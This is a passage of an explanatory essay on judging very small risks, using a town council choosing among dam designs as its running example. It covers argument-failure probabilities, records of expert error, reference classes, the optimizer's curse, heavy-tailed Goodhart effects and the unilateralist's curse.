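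Another complaint is that the method would forbid everything. No one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, and any attempted proof might contain a mistake. Another of Alexander's readers parodied the LHC debate by replacing the collider with cryptography and concluding that running a common security program threatened humanity. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel.

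That answer works for the pencil example, but it also means that the method only has force when someone can describe how one choice might cause a disaster that the alternative would not. A dam above a town easily meets this condition. Much of the disagreement about the LHC is over whether it does too. Ord and colleagues go too far when they say that their method could only mislead if decision theory itself were flawed, because correct algebra still gives a bad answer if the numbers put into it are bad.

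They also apply the method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and people should take safety reports at face value. In the earlier example, the risk would then be 0.9 × one in a billion + 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in 10 million. This is ten times lower than their own estimate but a hundred times higher than the report's. The result would fall to roughly twice the report's figure only if a reader were about 99.9% sure that the paper was wrong.

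### When a very small probability is justified

Some writers think that people have become too reluctant to use very small probabilities. Yudkowsky said that he could not make a million statements as authoritative as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and expect to be wrong only about once. In *Advancing Certainty*, the pseudonymous komponisto (2010) objects that a million statements *sounds* like a lot because we imagine a tired person making them, whereas a probability should measure how strong the evidence is. On this view, someone who believes that their model may be wrong needs a reason for that belief, as for any other.

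People often cite past mistakes as a reason to doubt current reasoning. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that evolution by natural selection was impossible. komponisto replied that scientists now know what Kelvin got wrong and can avoid it, so his failure is weaker evidence that their calculations are wrong. Alexander answered in a comment that the right comparison is with past scientists who also knew about their predecessors' mistakes and planned to avoid them, a group that might have included Kelvin. This seems right to me in that correcting a known error does not remove the unknown ones.

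Some arguments deserve extreme confidence. Hallquist (2013), in *Yes, Virginia, You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain That 53 Is Prime*, argues that odds of more than a million to one are often reasonable. If 53 were not prime, it would have a prime factor no greater than its square root, which is less than 8. The only candidates are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and none of them divides 53. Anyone can check this in a few seconds, and many people have. An argument with 30 steps that only a handful of specialists have read deserves much less confidence.

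Lotteries also depend on tiny probabilities, but the formula doesn't justify buying a ticket. A commenter on *Advancing Certainty* considered someone who calculates that a ticket is a bad buy, then worries that the calculation might be wrong. This possibility makes the ticket attractive only if a wrong calculation means that they will probably win the jackpot. It is far more likely that the ticket is worth about as much as any other, which is less than it costs. Similarly, the council shouldn't assume that a dam will collapse just because its safety argument contains a mistake.

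A more recent criticism is that people make up the probabilities they need. Some defenders of the claim that humanity's distant future could be enormously valuable say that even a 1% chance of its being true would be enough to justify acting on it. David Thorstad (2025) replies in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* that anyone can invent endless possibilities with huge stakes, such as a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever. These can't all be true together, so most must have tiny probabilities, and anyone who assigns one of them 1% needs to justify that number.

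The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the people Thorstad criticizes, replied that his 1% was only an illustration, and that showing a claim to be unproven, or even unlikely, does not show that its probability is small enough to ignore. Both can be right. Thorstad's demand for evidence is fairly easy to meet for the chance of argument failure, because people keep records of arguments that failed. It is harder to meet for the risk if the argument fails. The council can use evidence from past dam collapses, but there is no record of colliders destroying planets.

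*The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* contains a related warning that "uncertainty is not evidence". Someone who knows little about a subject may think it overconfident to put a probability below 10%, even though the true figure could be 1 in 10,000. The council's 1 chance in 5 could be too high for the same reason.

But the essay's main example shows that ignorance can also make a stated risk too *low*. Suppose two satellites seem to be heading straight for each other, and passing within 10 meters counts as a collision. If the tracking error is typically about 10 meters, a simple calculation along one dimension gives a 68% chance of collision. If the error is typically 1,000 meters, the same calculation gives 0.8%, because the satellites could be far from where they seem to be. Some commenters replied that there is no paradox, since satellites rarely collide and a low probability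 is correct for someone who knows almost nothing. But someone who sees only the 0.8% can't tell whether it came from good measurements or from hardly any, and the council can't tell this about its one-in-a-million estimate either.

The council can work out how far its guess could be wrong before the decision would change. With the chances of argument failure in the table, B is the best design if the risk when the argument fails is between about 1% and 33%, so the council doesn't need to defend 20% in particular. A is best below that range, and C is best above it.

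The decision is more sensitive to the chance that A's safety argument is unsound. If A's engineers could show that this chance was below about 1 in 670, rather than 1 in 100, A would rank first again. They would need to explain why their argument is that much more reliable than others of its kind, and the council would need to know how often those others have failed.

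## How often careful experts have been badly wrong

Nobody keeps a full record of safety arguments and how they turned out, so the council has to use error rates from other careful work, such as scientific papers, laboratory measurements and rocket launches. Each rate measures a slightly different kind of failure, which affects how the council can use it in the formula for the overall risk.

### Papers and calculations

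Journals retract a paper when they decide readers can't rely on its findings. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research, that found about 6 retractions per 100,000 papers. The analysts estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Unintentional errors, rather than misconduct, accounted for 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002. If that share holds, the estimated retraction rate for unintentional errors would be between 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 160.

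Design A would rank first again at 1 in 670, which falls inside this range, so we can't tell from retraction rates whether it should. Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the error rate, because many papers have serious flaws that nobody notices or that journals don't think justify a retraction. They also suspect that error rates are higher in applied sciences than in the hard sciences, so the rate for a dam analysis may be higher too.

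To estimate how often people slip in arithmetic, Ord and colleagues look at hospitals, where staff calculate drug doses knowing that a mistake could kill someone. Studies of drug charts found errors at rates from 1.2% to 31%, with a median of about 5%. Between 15% and 40% of these were errors in the dose, so staff got the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. Risk analysts have more time to check their work, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude more reliable. Their guess is 1 mistake in 1,000 simple calculations. At that rate, a report with 100 such calculations would have a roughly 10% chance (1 − 0.999^100) of containing at least one mistake.

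Most of those mistakes would be harmless. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, largely because of rounding and copying errors. Audits of spreadsheets in real use found errors in about 88% of them. Even if each formula has only a 1% chance of being wrong, a spreadsheet with 200 formulas has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. Few of those errors would be fundamental, so the 88% figure can't be used to estimate the chance of argument failure.

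Even a small mistake can cause a complete failure. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because a contractor's software produced figures in imperial units and NASA's software treated them as metric. Programmers used a standard Java search routine for nine years before anyone found a bug that appeared only in searches of very long lists. The engineers' software could similarly work well for ordinary water levels and fail for the extreme flood that matters most.

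### Measurements and their error bars

Scientists usually report a measurement with a *standard uncertainty*, an estimate of how far the result is likely to be from the true value. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 5% of results should miss by more than two standard uncertainties, and fewer than one in a million by more than five. Later, more precise measurements show how often the earlier results missed by that much.

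Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron in 1912. Fifteen years later, physicists found that his result was off by 0.6%, or three times its standard uncertainty, because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Results that agree can also be inaccurate. Before 1973, six measurements of a quantity in particle physics agreed reasonably well, but more accurate ones have since differed from their average by about seven standard deviations, and nobody has found out why. Henrion and Fischhoff (2002) give both examples in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, first published in 1986. They also counted how often new results fell more than 2.3 standard deviations from old ones, which should happen 2% of the time. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) report in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* that it happened in about 10% to 40% of cases.

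*An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter, 1994) compared old measurements with new ones that were at least four times as precise. It used 79 pairs of measurements for particle masses and lifetimes, 185 for the magnetism of atomic nuclei and 76 for neutron scattering. Between 15% and 30% of the old values differed from the new ones by more than two standard deviations. About 5% differed by more than four, some 700 times as many as expected under a normal distribution.

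He explains the pattern by supposing that the true spread of errors is larger than the stated one by a factor that varies from case to case, with a number *u* measuring how much it varies. The chance of missing by more than *x* stated standard deviations is then roughly e^(−x/(0.7u + 0.6)), when *u* is at least 1 and *x* is at least 3. Laboratory measurements fit a *u* of about 1, which gives a 2% chance of missing by more than five stated standard deviations. Forecasts of population and energy use fit a *u* of about 3, which gives a 16% chance.

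Shlyakhter left out any measurement that missed by more than ten standard deviations, to exclude outright mistakes. That makes sense in a study of ordinary overconfidence, but the council is worried about outright mistakes. The rule excluded many American energy forecasts for 1990. Of the 544 forecasts in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter 1994), 144 missed by more than 100 times their stated uncertainty. Some of the stated ranges may have been absurdly narrow, but such ranges gave users very little information about the likely error.

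In a much larger study, *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, Bailey divided the difference by the combined uncertainty, √(u₁² + u₂²), where u₁ and u₂ are the two standard uncertainties. For example, 80 ± 3 and 100 ± 4 differ by 20 and have a combined uncertainty of 5, so they disagree by 4 standard uncertainties.

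| Field | Measurements | Disagree by more than 2 | By more than 5 | By more than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research | 5,580 | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Particle physics | 8,469 | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 12,380 | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 14,097 | 35% | 12% | 4.2% |
| Normal distribution | | 4.6% | 0.00006% | practically 0 |

The laboratories in the fourth row did worst, possibly because they worked blind. They all measured the same thing, such as the age of an archaeological sample, without knowing the expected answer or each other's results. Physicists usually know what earlier teams found, and Bailey noticed that their results agree better when they publish around the same time. Expectations or shared methods may therefore hide some of the error in the other fields.

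Careful people can do much better in work they know well. When six leading national laboratories measured physical standards such as length and mass, extreme disagreements were far rarer. But the same six did no better than others at chemical analysis, such as measuring mercury in salmon, so a good record in one kind of work evidently doesn't carry over to another.

The 2% of measurements with such large errors can still be useful. An error of 0.6%, like the one in the charge of the electron, is much smaller than the margins engineers build into a dam. The danger comes when someone uses error bars to calculate a very small probability. Suppose a dam will collapse only if the rock is more than five standard uncertainties weaker than the surveyors measured. Under a normal distribution, the chance of that is below one in a million. If rock surveys are about as reliable as physics measurements,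 the chance is nearer 1 in 100, which is half of the 2% because the other half of large errors would mean the rock was stronger than measured.

### Predicted and actual accidents

The Space Shuttle allows a more direct comparison, because NASA officially predicted one failure in 100,000 launches (Fast Company, 2024) and then flew 135 missions. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of *Challenger*, found that working engineers gave figures closer to 1 in 100. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

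NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, *Challenger* on the 25th and *Columbia* in 2003. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. The engineers' estimate implied one or two losses. Two accidents are too few to determine the rate precisely, and a true risk anywhere from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 550 per flight would fit them reasonably well.

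When the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA's analysts estimated in hindsight that the risk of losing a Shuttle had been roughly 1 in 10 per flight early on and 1 in 90 by the end. Even the engineers had been too optimistic about the early years. At 1 in 10 per flight, the Shuttle had only about an 8% chance of surviving the 24 flights before the *Challenger* disaster, and each success must have made the managers' figure seem more reasonable.

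The flights had also produced warnings. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, in one case burning a third of the way through, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to burn at all. The burning showed that the engineers did not understand how the joint behaved, so nobody could say how much worse the damage might get.

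The Shuttle's 1 in 100,000 figure is better evidence of what happens when an organization needs a particular answer than of a flaw in formal risk analysis. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation put the chance of a successful mission so low that it discouraged NASA from doing more such calculations until after *Challenger*.

Nuclear power is a fairer test of formal analysis. In 1975, the American government's Reactor Safety Study put the chance that a reactor's core would melt at about 1 in 20,000 per year. The world's power reactors have now run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years, and five large ones have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is a rate of about 1 in 4,000 per year, five times the study's figure. A single tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, and counting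 them as one accident lowers the rate to about 1 in 7,000.

Even this comparison is rough, because the study covered American designs and the Chernobyl reactor was very different. But the analysts seem to have been wrong by a factor of three to five, whereas the Shuttle's managers were wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. The analysts' main fault was claiming too much precision. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) quotes official reviewers who were "certain" that the study had understated its error bands but could not say by how much.

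### Mechanisms that experts missed

A risk estimate that is wrong by a factor of five is inconvenient, but a fundamental error can make the estimate meaningless. Individual cases show what such errors look like beforehand, but not how often they happen.

On March 1, 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. They had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The designers understood nuclear physics very well, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Ord and colleagues stress that this was a serious experiment in a hard science, carried out by people who knew the stakes were high.

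The engineers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, also had a good theory but an incomplete model. Leon Moisseiff, then one of the leading bridge designers, calculated that a long suspension bridge could safely be much lighter and thinner than earlier ones. He was right about the weight of traffic and the steady push of the wind. But wind can also twist a flexible deck, and the twisting changes the airflow in a way that strengthens the motion. In November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, a wind of about 40 miles per hour twisted it until it collapsed. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the previous century, so there was evidence of the danger, but Moisseiff's calculations did not account for it.

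Lord Kelvin made a larger mistake. From the flow of heat through the ground, he calculated that the Earth had been cooling for 20 to 40 million years. Its real age is about 4.5 billion years. Ord and colleagues describe this as a failure of theory, because nobody in Kelvin's day knew that radioactive elements heat the Earth from within. That excuses him a little too easily, because in 1895, the year before radioactivity was discovered, his former assistant John Perry pointed out that heat might travel more easily deep inside the Earth than near the surface. With that one change, Kelvin's own method allowed an age of billions of years.

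Perry needed only existing physics and a willingness to vary an assumption that everyone else had left alone. For more than 30 years, biologists believed that human cells have 48 chromosomes rather than 46, a simpler mistake that they could have corrected by counting again.

A whole field can also build on an assumption it knows is unproved. The Exponential Time Hypothesis stated, roughly, that the time needed to solve a standard logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Computer scientists had used it for over 20 years to argue that many other problems are hard. In October 2026, an AI system at OpenAI refuted it with a computer-checked proof. The results that had assumed the hypothesis lost that support, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

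Those results had shown only that certain problems are hard *if* the hypothesis is true, and that is still correct. A stated risk also holds only if its assumptions are true. The computer scientists had at least named the hypothesis each time they used it, so they could quickly tell which results were affected. The council's engineers should likewise name the geological survey each time they rely on it, since all three designs depend on it.

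### Experiments on what people overlook

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012, first published in 1978) tested whether people notice that an analysis is incomplete. They used a *fault tree*, a diagram with a branch for each possible cause of a failure, to show why a car might not start. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". People who saw it attributed 7.8% of failures to the seventh branch.

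Another group saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. These causes now belonged under "all other problems", so that branch should have risen to 46.8%. Slovic and colleagues report that it only doubled. People added about 8 percentage points to it, although the missing causes accounted for 39, and gave most of the difference to the causes still listed. In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as students.

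One defense of these people is that they reasonably trusted the diagram to leave out only minor causes, since anyone who draws a fault tree presumably includes the main ones. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation along with two others, that people fail to think of the missing causes and that they are unsure what "all other problems" covers. Even if the trust is reasonable, it doesn't help the council, which would be relying in the same way on whoever drew the fault tree for the dam.

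Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment that measured confidence directly. People said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time, so they were wrong about once in ten rather than once in a million. A 20-minute lecture on probability reduced this overconfidence only somewhat.

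These were ordinary people answering quiz questions, but experts can do badly too. Seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation gave way. Each gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed. If each range had really had a 50% chance, independently of the others, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128. But the engineers probably shared methods, and they were all predicting the same embankment, so the seven misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports a 2020 survey in which experts gave ranges that should have contained the outcome 75% of the time. Fewer than half did, and laypeople did even worse.

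Some experts are good at judging how likely they are to be right. Hammitt and Shlyakhter point to weather forecasters, whose probabilities of rain match how often it rains, and to doctors estimating whether patients will survive. Forecasters make many similar predictions and soon learn whether they were right. Dam engineers get little such practice at predicting collapses. An article in Issues in Science and Technology argues that nobody can tell which experts know the limits of their knowledge unless the experts state how confident they are and someone checks this against what happened.

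A small exercise with a puzzle game suggests how people become overconfident in their plans. The teacher of a planning workshop asked three young AI safety researchers to solve a level of the game *Baba Is You*. Players normally learn its odd rules by trying things out, but the researchers had to write a complete plan before making a move. Each decided that the level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, gave that assumption about a 70% chance of being true, and went ahead. When the plan failed, they found another assumption and again gave it about 70%. All nine predictions were wrong. If each had really had a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of all nine being wrong would have been about 1 in 50,000.

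A reader of the teacher's account objected that the researchers' reasoning was partly sound. Every level of the game has a solution, so if the level is impossible without a certain assumption, that assumption must be true. Their mistake was to think they had ruled out everything else. This is a fair point, and it makes the exercise more worrying as a guide to real decisions, because the council has no guarantee that a safe dam can be built in its valley.

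Results from three people with three attempts each are weak evidence about anyone else, and the game's designer meant the levels to be counterintuitive. A later group, which included more experienced people, did better. One member solved the level on the first attempt, and another correctly estimated a low chance of success. A third expected to be surprised and gave each of three attempts about a 50% chance of success, but was still shaken by how strange the mistakes were.

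### Choosing a reference class

To turn any of these records into a number for design A, the council has to choose a *reference class*, the group of past cases whose failure rate it will use. NASA's managers and Feynman also disagreed about which class to use. A safety officer had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier rocket launches and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket, because the total included the early failures of new designs. He thought special care with parts and inspections might bring the rate down to 1 in 100, but he doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that with a crew on board the probability of success was necessarily close to 1.

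Feynman and the officials both adjusted the rate because the Shuttle was special in some way. Feynman gave a reason for the size of each adjustment, while the officials assumed the answer they wanted. The council will be tempted to do what the officials did, because any dam differs from other dams in some way.

Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when the reservoir first fills. The council can use this rate to estimate how often safety arguments are unsound. If nearly all the dams that failed had unsound arguments, and an unsound argument means a 1 in 5 chance of collapse, then about 1 in 60 arguments is unsound (1/300 divided by 1/5). The council had assumed 1 in 100 for the novel design A and 1 in 10,000 for the old-fashioned C. The first looks a little optimistic, and the second would make C's argument more than 150 times as reliable as the average.

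That average may be out of date. The International Commission on Large Dams found in 1995 that about 2.2% of large dams built before 1951 had failed, compared with less than 0.5% of those built later. But at 1 in 300 all three designs would be worse than not building, so the council can't dismiss the figure without good reason. If it believes its dams are safer, it should be able to say which causes of past failures they avoid and how many of those failures each one produced.

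Narrowing the reference class can raise the estimated rate of error. Castle Bravo looks like a freak accident among more than 1,000 American nuclear tests, but it was also one of six in the Castle series, which tested new kinds of hydrogen bomb. At least three of those six missed their predicted yields by a factor of two or more, one of them because the bomb barely worked. The rate for the series is the better guide for someone about to test another new design, although six tests is a very small sample.

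No rule determines which class is correct. The council can choose two or three classes before it knows their failure rates, so that it isn't tempted to pick the most convenient. It can then check whether they lead to the same decision. If they don't, the decision depends on how unusual the dam is, which engineers can investigate.

The council should not build its reference class from famous cases. People remember Castle Bravo, Tacoma Narrows and Kelvin because the experts were wrong, while the thousands of bridges that stayed up get little attention. Slovic and colleagues describe a study of two American newspapers that ran about three times as many articles about murders as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Readers' estimates of deaths from each cause were distorted in much the same way. *Judged frequency of lethal events* (Lichtenstein,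 Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people who were told to avoid these biases could not. The council therefore has to start from a full list, such as every large dam that a country built in a given decade, and count the failures.

Counting only failures creates the opposite problem, because many unsound arguments never cause an accident. Bailey recounts that physicists ran one of CERN's colliders for five years before they discovered that current leaking from a nearby railway was disturbing its magnets. A dam on badly surveyed rock may stand for a century if no severe flood or earthquake occurs. Accident records therefore understate the chance of argument failure. The council would make a serious mistake if it took 1 in 300 as that chance and then multiplied it by 1 in 5, because the 1 in 300 already leaves out dams that survived despite a bad argument, and multiplying would adjust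 for their survival a second time.

Even a complete count gives the rate for an average dam, and design A is not average, because the council picked it for having the best figures.

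## Correcting for having picked the plan that looked best

Every estimate of a plan's value contains some error, and the plan with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose value was overestimated. Someone who always picks that plan should therefore expect it to turn out worse than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even when the estimates are *unbiased*, meaning that the errors for any given plan average out to zero.

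In their simplest example, three plans are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each one separately, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is zero on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With two plans the highest averages 0.56, and with ten it averages 1.54. If the standard deviation were 10 million, the highest estimate for ten worthless dams would average about 15 million.

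To see where the bias comes from, suppose two plans are equally good and the analyst is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each plan's value by 10 million, with the two errors independent. In three of the four combinations, at least one estimate is too high, and the analyst picks a plan with such an estimate. The chosen estimate is therefore too high by 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10, or 5 million, on average.

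Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short general proof that the plan with the highest estimate is, on average, worth no more than that estimate. Let V be a plan's estimate and μ its true value. Suppose plan i has the highest estimate and plan j is truly best. Then V_i ≥ V_j and μ_i ≤ μ_j, so V_i − μ_i ≥ V_j − μ_j. The estimate for j is unbiased, so V_j − μ_j averages zero. The disappointment, V_i − μ_i, must therefore average zero or more.

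The disappointment is smaller when the plans differ more. Smith and Winkler simulated three plans and reported an average disappointment of 0.22 when the plans' true values were one standard deviation apart, and 0.05 when they were two apart. A consultant then noticed a problem with the figures, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction. The simulation had contained an error, and the correct averages were 0.54 and 0.21. Their general conclusion still held.

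Errors that the plans share have the opposite effect. If the analyst in the two-plan case always either overestimated both plans or underestimated both, the chosen estimate would be right on average. The bad geological survey was a shared error.

Big construction projects tend to cost more and deliver less than their planners forecast, and some researchers blame planners who deliberately mislead the public. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, show that this pattern could arise even if every forecast were unbiased, because governments build the projects that look best. Both explanations could be true. Eliasson and Fosgerau also find that ranking projects by their ratio of benefits to costs remains useful when both are very uncertain.

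### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, which describes what one would have expected of such a plan before analyzing it. Suppose the true values of similar plans follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and that the analyst's errors have a standard deviation of t. Given an estimate V, the probability of each possible true value μ is proportional to:

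exp(−(μ − m)² / 2s²) × exp(−(V − μ)² / 2t²)

The first factor comes from the prior and the second from the estimate. Their product is another normal curve, whose mean is at its peak, where (μ − m)/s² = (V − μ)/t². Solving for μ gives the corrected estimate:

μ = αV + (1 − α)m, where α = 1 / (1 + t²/s²)

If the analyst makes no errors, α is 1 and the estimate doesn't change. If the errors are as large as the real differences between plans, α is 1/2 and the estimate moves halfway to the prior mean. When the prior is right, the corrected figure is the average true value of plans with that estimate, so the plan with the highest corrected figure will not, on average, turn out worse than that figure.

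Ignoring the risk of collapse for now, suppose dams in similar valleys are worth 60 million on average, with a standard deviation of 20 million. The engineers have little experience with a novel design like A, so their errors are larger for A than for B or C.

| Design | Estimate | Standard deviation of error | Weight on the estimate (α) | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 0.20 | 68 |
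| B | 90 | 10 | 0.80 | 84 |
| C | 60 | 5 | 0.94 | 60 |

Design B now ranks first. The correction changed the order because the estimate for A was much noisier. If all three estimates had equally large errors, they would shrink toward 60 but stay in the same order.

In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities. The true number of lives saved per million dollars had the same distribution for all 30, but the errors in the estimates were four times as large for 15 "speculative" charities as for the other 15. Choosing the highest raw estimate meant choosing a speculative charity 93% of the time, which was usually a mistake. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives. Choosing the highest corrected estimate did better still, and led to the right kind of charity about 75% of the time.

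### A hidden flaw among 100 plans

Shrinking A's value from 100 million to 68 million does not account for the 100,000 million the town would lose in a collapse. The formula also assumes normally distributed errors, which are mostly modest. A fundamental error is rare and large, and choosing the plan that looks best is much more likely to pick it out.

Suppose an analyst scores 100 plans whose true merit follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each plan independently has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that raises its score by 3, and the scores are otherwise accurate. For a dam, the flaw could be a software error that makes a dangerously thin wall look strong as well as cheap.

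The chance that none of the 100 plans is flawed is 0.99^100, or 37%. The chance that exactly one is flawed is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99^99, also 37%. In that case, the flawed plan's score averages 3, while the best score among the 99 sound plans averages about 2.5, and the flawed plan ranks first 68% of the time.

| Number of flawed plans | Probability | Chance that a flawed plan scores highest | Product |
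|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 37% | 68% | 25% |
| 2 | 18% | 88% | 16% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 95% | 8% |
| Total | 100% | | 49% |

For an exact check, let φ(x) be the height of the standard normal curve at x and Φ(x) the area under the curve to the left of x. A given plan scores below x with probability 0.99Φ(x) + 0.01Φ(x − 3), and the probability that the other 99 all score below x is that expression raised to the power of 99. The chance that the winner is flawed is therefore 100 × 0.01 × ∫ φ(x − 3) [0.99Φ(x) + 0.01Φ(x − 3)]^99 dx, which comes to 0.488.

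A flaw that affects 1 plan in 100 thus affects about half of the winners. If a flawed dam has a 1 in 5 chance of collapsing, the winning dam has roughly a 1 in 10 chance. With only three plans, the winner would be flawed about 3% of the time. But if the engineers' software tried 100 layouts and they showed the council only the best three, the council should count 100 plans rather than three.

The 49% depends on the numbers chosen. If the flaw adds only 1 to the score, the figure falls to 8%. If the flaw adds 3 but affects only 1 plan in 1,000, the figure is about 7%, which is still roughly 70 times the rate among all plans.

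The correction for normal errors does not help here. The flaws give the errors a standard deviation of about 0.3, so α is 0.92 for every plan. All the scores shrink a little, and the flawed plan still comes first.

A Bayesian calculation that allows for the flaw gives a very different answer. A plan that scores 4 is either sound with a merit of 4, which is extremely rare, or flawed with a merit of 1, which is fairly common. The odds that it is flawed are 0.01 × φ(1) to 0.99 × φ(4), or about 18 to 1. A plan that scores 2.5 has only a 17% chance of being flawed. Its expected merit is 2.0, compared with 1.2 for the plan that scores 4. The analyst should therefore prefer the plan that scores 2.5, even before counting the damage a flaw might do.

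### When extreme errors are common

The flaw in this example always adds 3, but real mistakes can be far larger, as in the American energy forecasts discussed earlier. Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* when extreme values are much more common than they would be under a normal curve. Under a normal curve, fewer than 1 in 100 of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean are at least five standard deviations above it.

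*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* examines how such errors affect selection. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. In the essay's model, a plan's score is its merit plus an independent error. If both are normally distributed, a very high score usually comes from a fair amount of each, so selecting plans with higher scores brings more merit. If only the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score almost always comes from a huge error and ordinary merit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) points out that even when two independent parts are both heavy-tailed, a large sum usually results from one extreme value.

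So as the council demands a higher score, the expected merit of the plans that pass can rise at first and then fall back to the average for all plans, which is no better than choosing at random. The opposite happens if merit has a much heavier tail than error, because then a few plans are far better than the rest and a high score is a good way to find them.

A reader of the essay objected that merit and error are rarely independent, because a measure that works in familiar cases may fail completely in strange ones. This objection is serious, and it makes the problem worse, because choosing the top score can then be worse on average than choosing at random, which can't happen when the errors are independent. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found that with some heavy-tailed errors, a higher score can go with lower merit, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's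 law* (2025) constructs a case in which the options with the least merit get the highest scores. These mathematical constructions prove that this can happen but don't indicate how often it does.

Repeated testing helps only if each test can go wrong in a different way. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated 50 firms, each with high or low skill. Each period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%. When each firm drew its luck once from a heavy-tailed distribution and kept it, the share of skilled firms rose at first and then sank back toward the initial 50%, because the survivors were mostly extremely lucky firms. When firms drew new luck each period, the share of skilled firms kept rising. Rerunning the engineers' software on design A is like keeping the same luck, while bringing in a second team with its own survey and methods would be more like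 a new draw.

### When any one party can go ahead

A similar bias arises when several parties judge a single plan and any one of them can carry it out alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that every party cares only about the common good and acts if it estimates the plan's value to be above zero. Whether the plan goes ahead then depends only on the most optimistic party's estimate.

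Let V be the plan's true value and F(d) the probability that a party's error is below d. Each party holds back with probability F(−V), and if their errors are independent, all N hold back with probability F(−V)^N. At least one therefore goes ahead with probability 1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose several towns could each build a dam that would endanger the whole valley. The dam's true value is −1, and the towns' estimates of it have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. A single town would build it 16% of the time. With four towns, the chance that at least one builds it is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. If they all relied on the same survey, extra towns would add less risk, but their agreement would be weaker evidence.

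Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many others could have done the same. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

One remedy is for each party to require more than a positive estimate before acting. If the true values of such plans are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, each of two parties should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. The parties could also share their evidence or take a vote. Letting one person decide for everyone would also remove the bias if that person were chosen for a trait unrelated to optimism, such as being the tallest. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the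 pause held until a conference the next year settled on safety guidelines.

When any party can veto a plan, the bias is reversed. The most pessimistic party then decides and blocks too many good plans.

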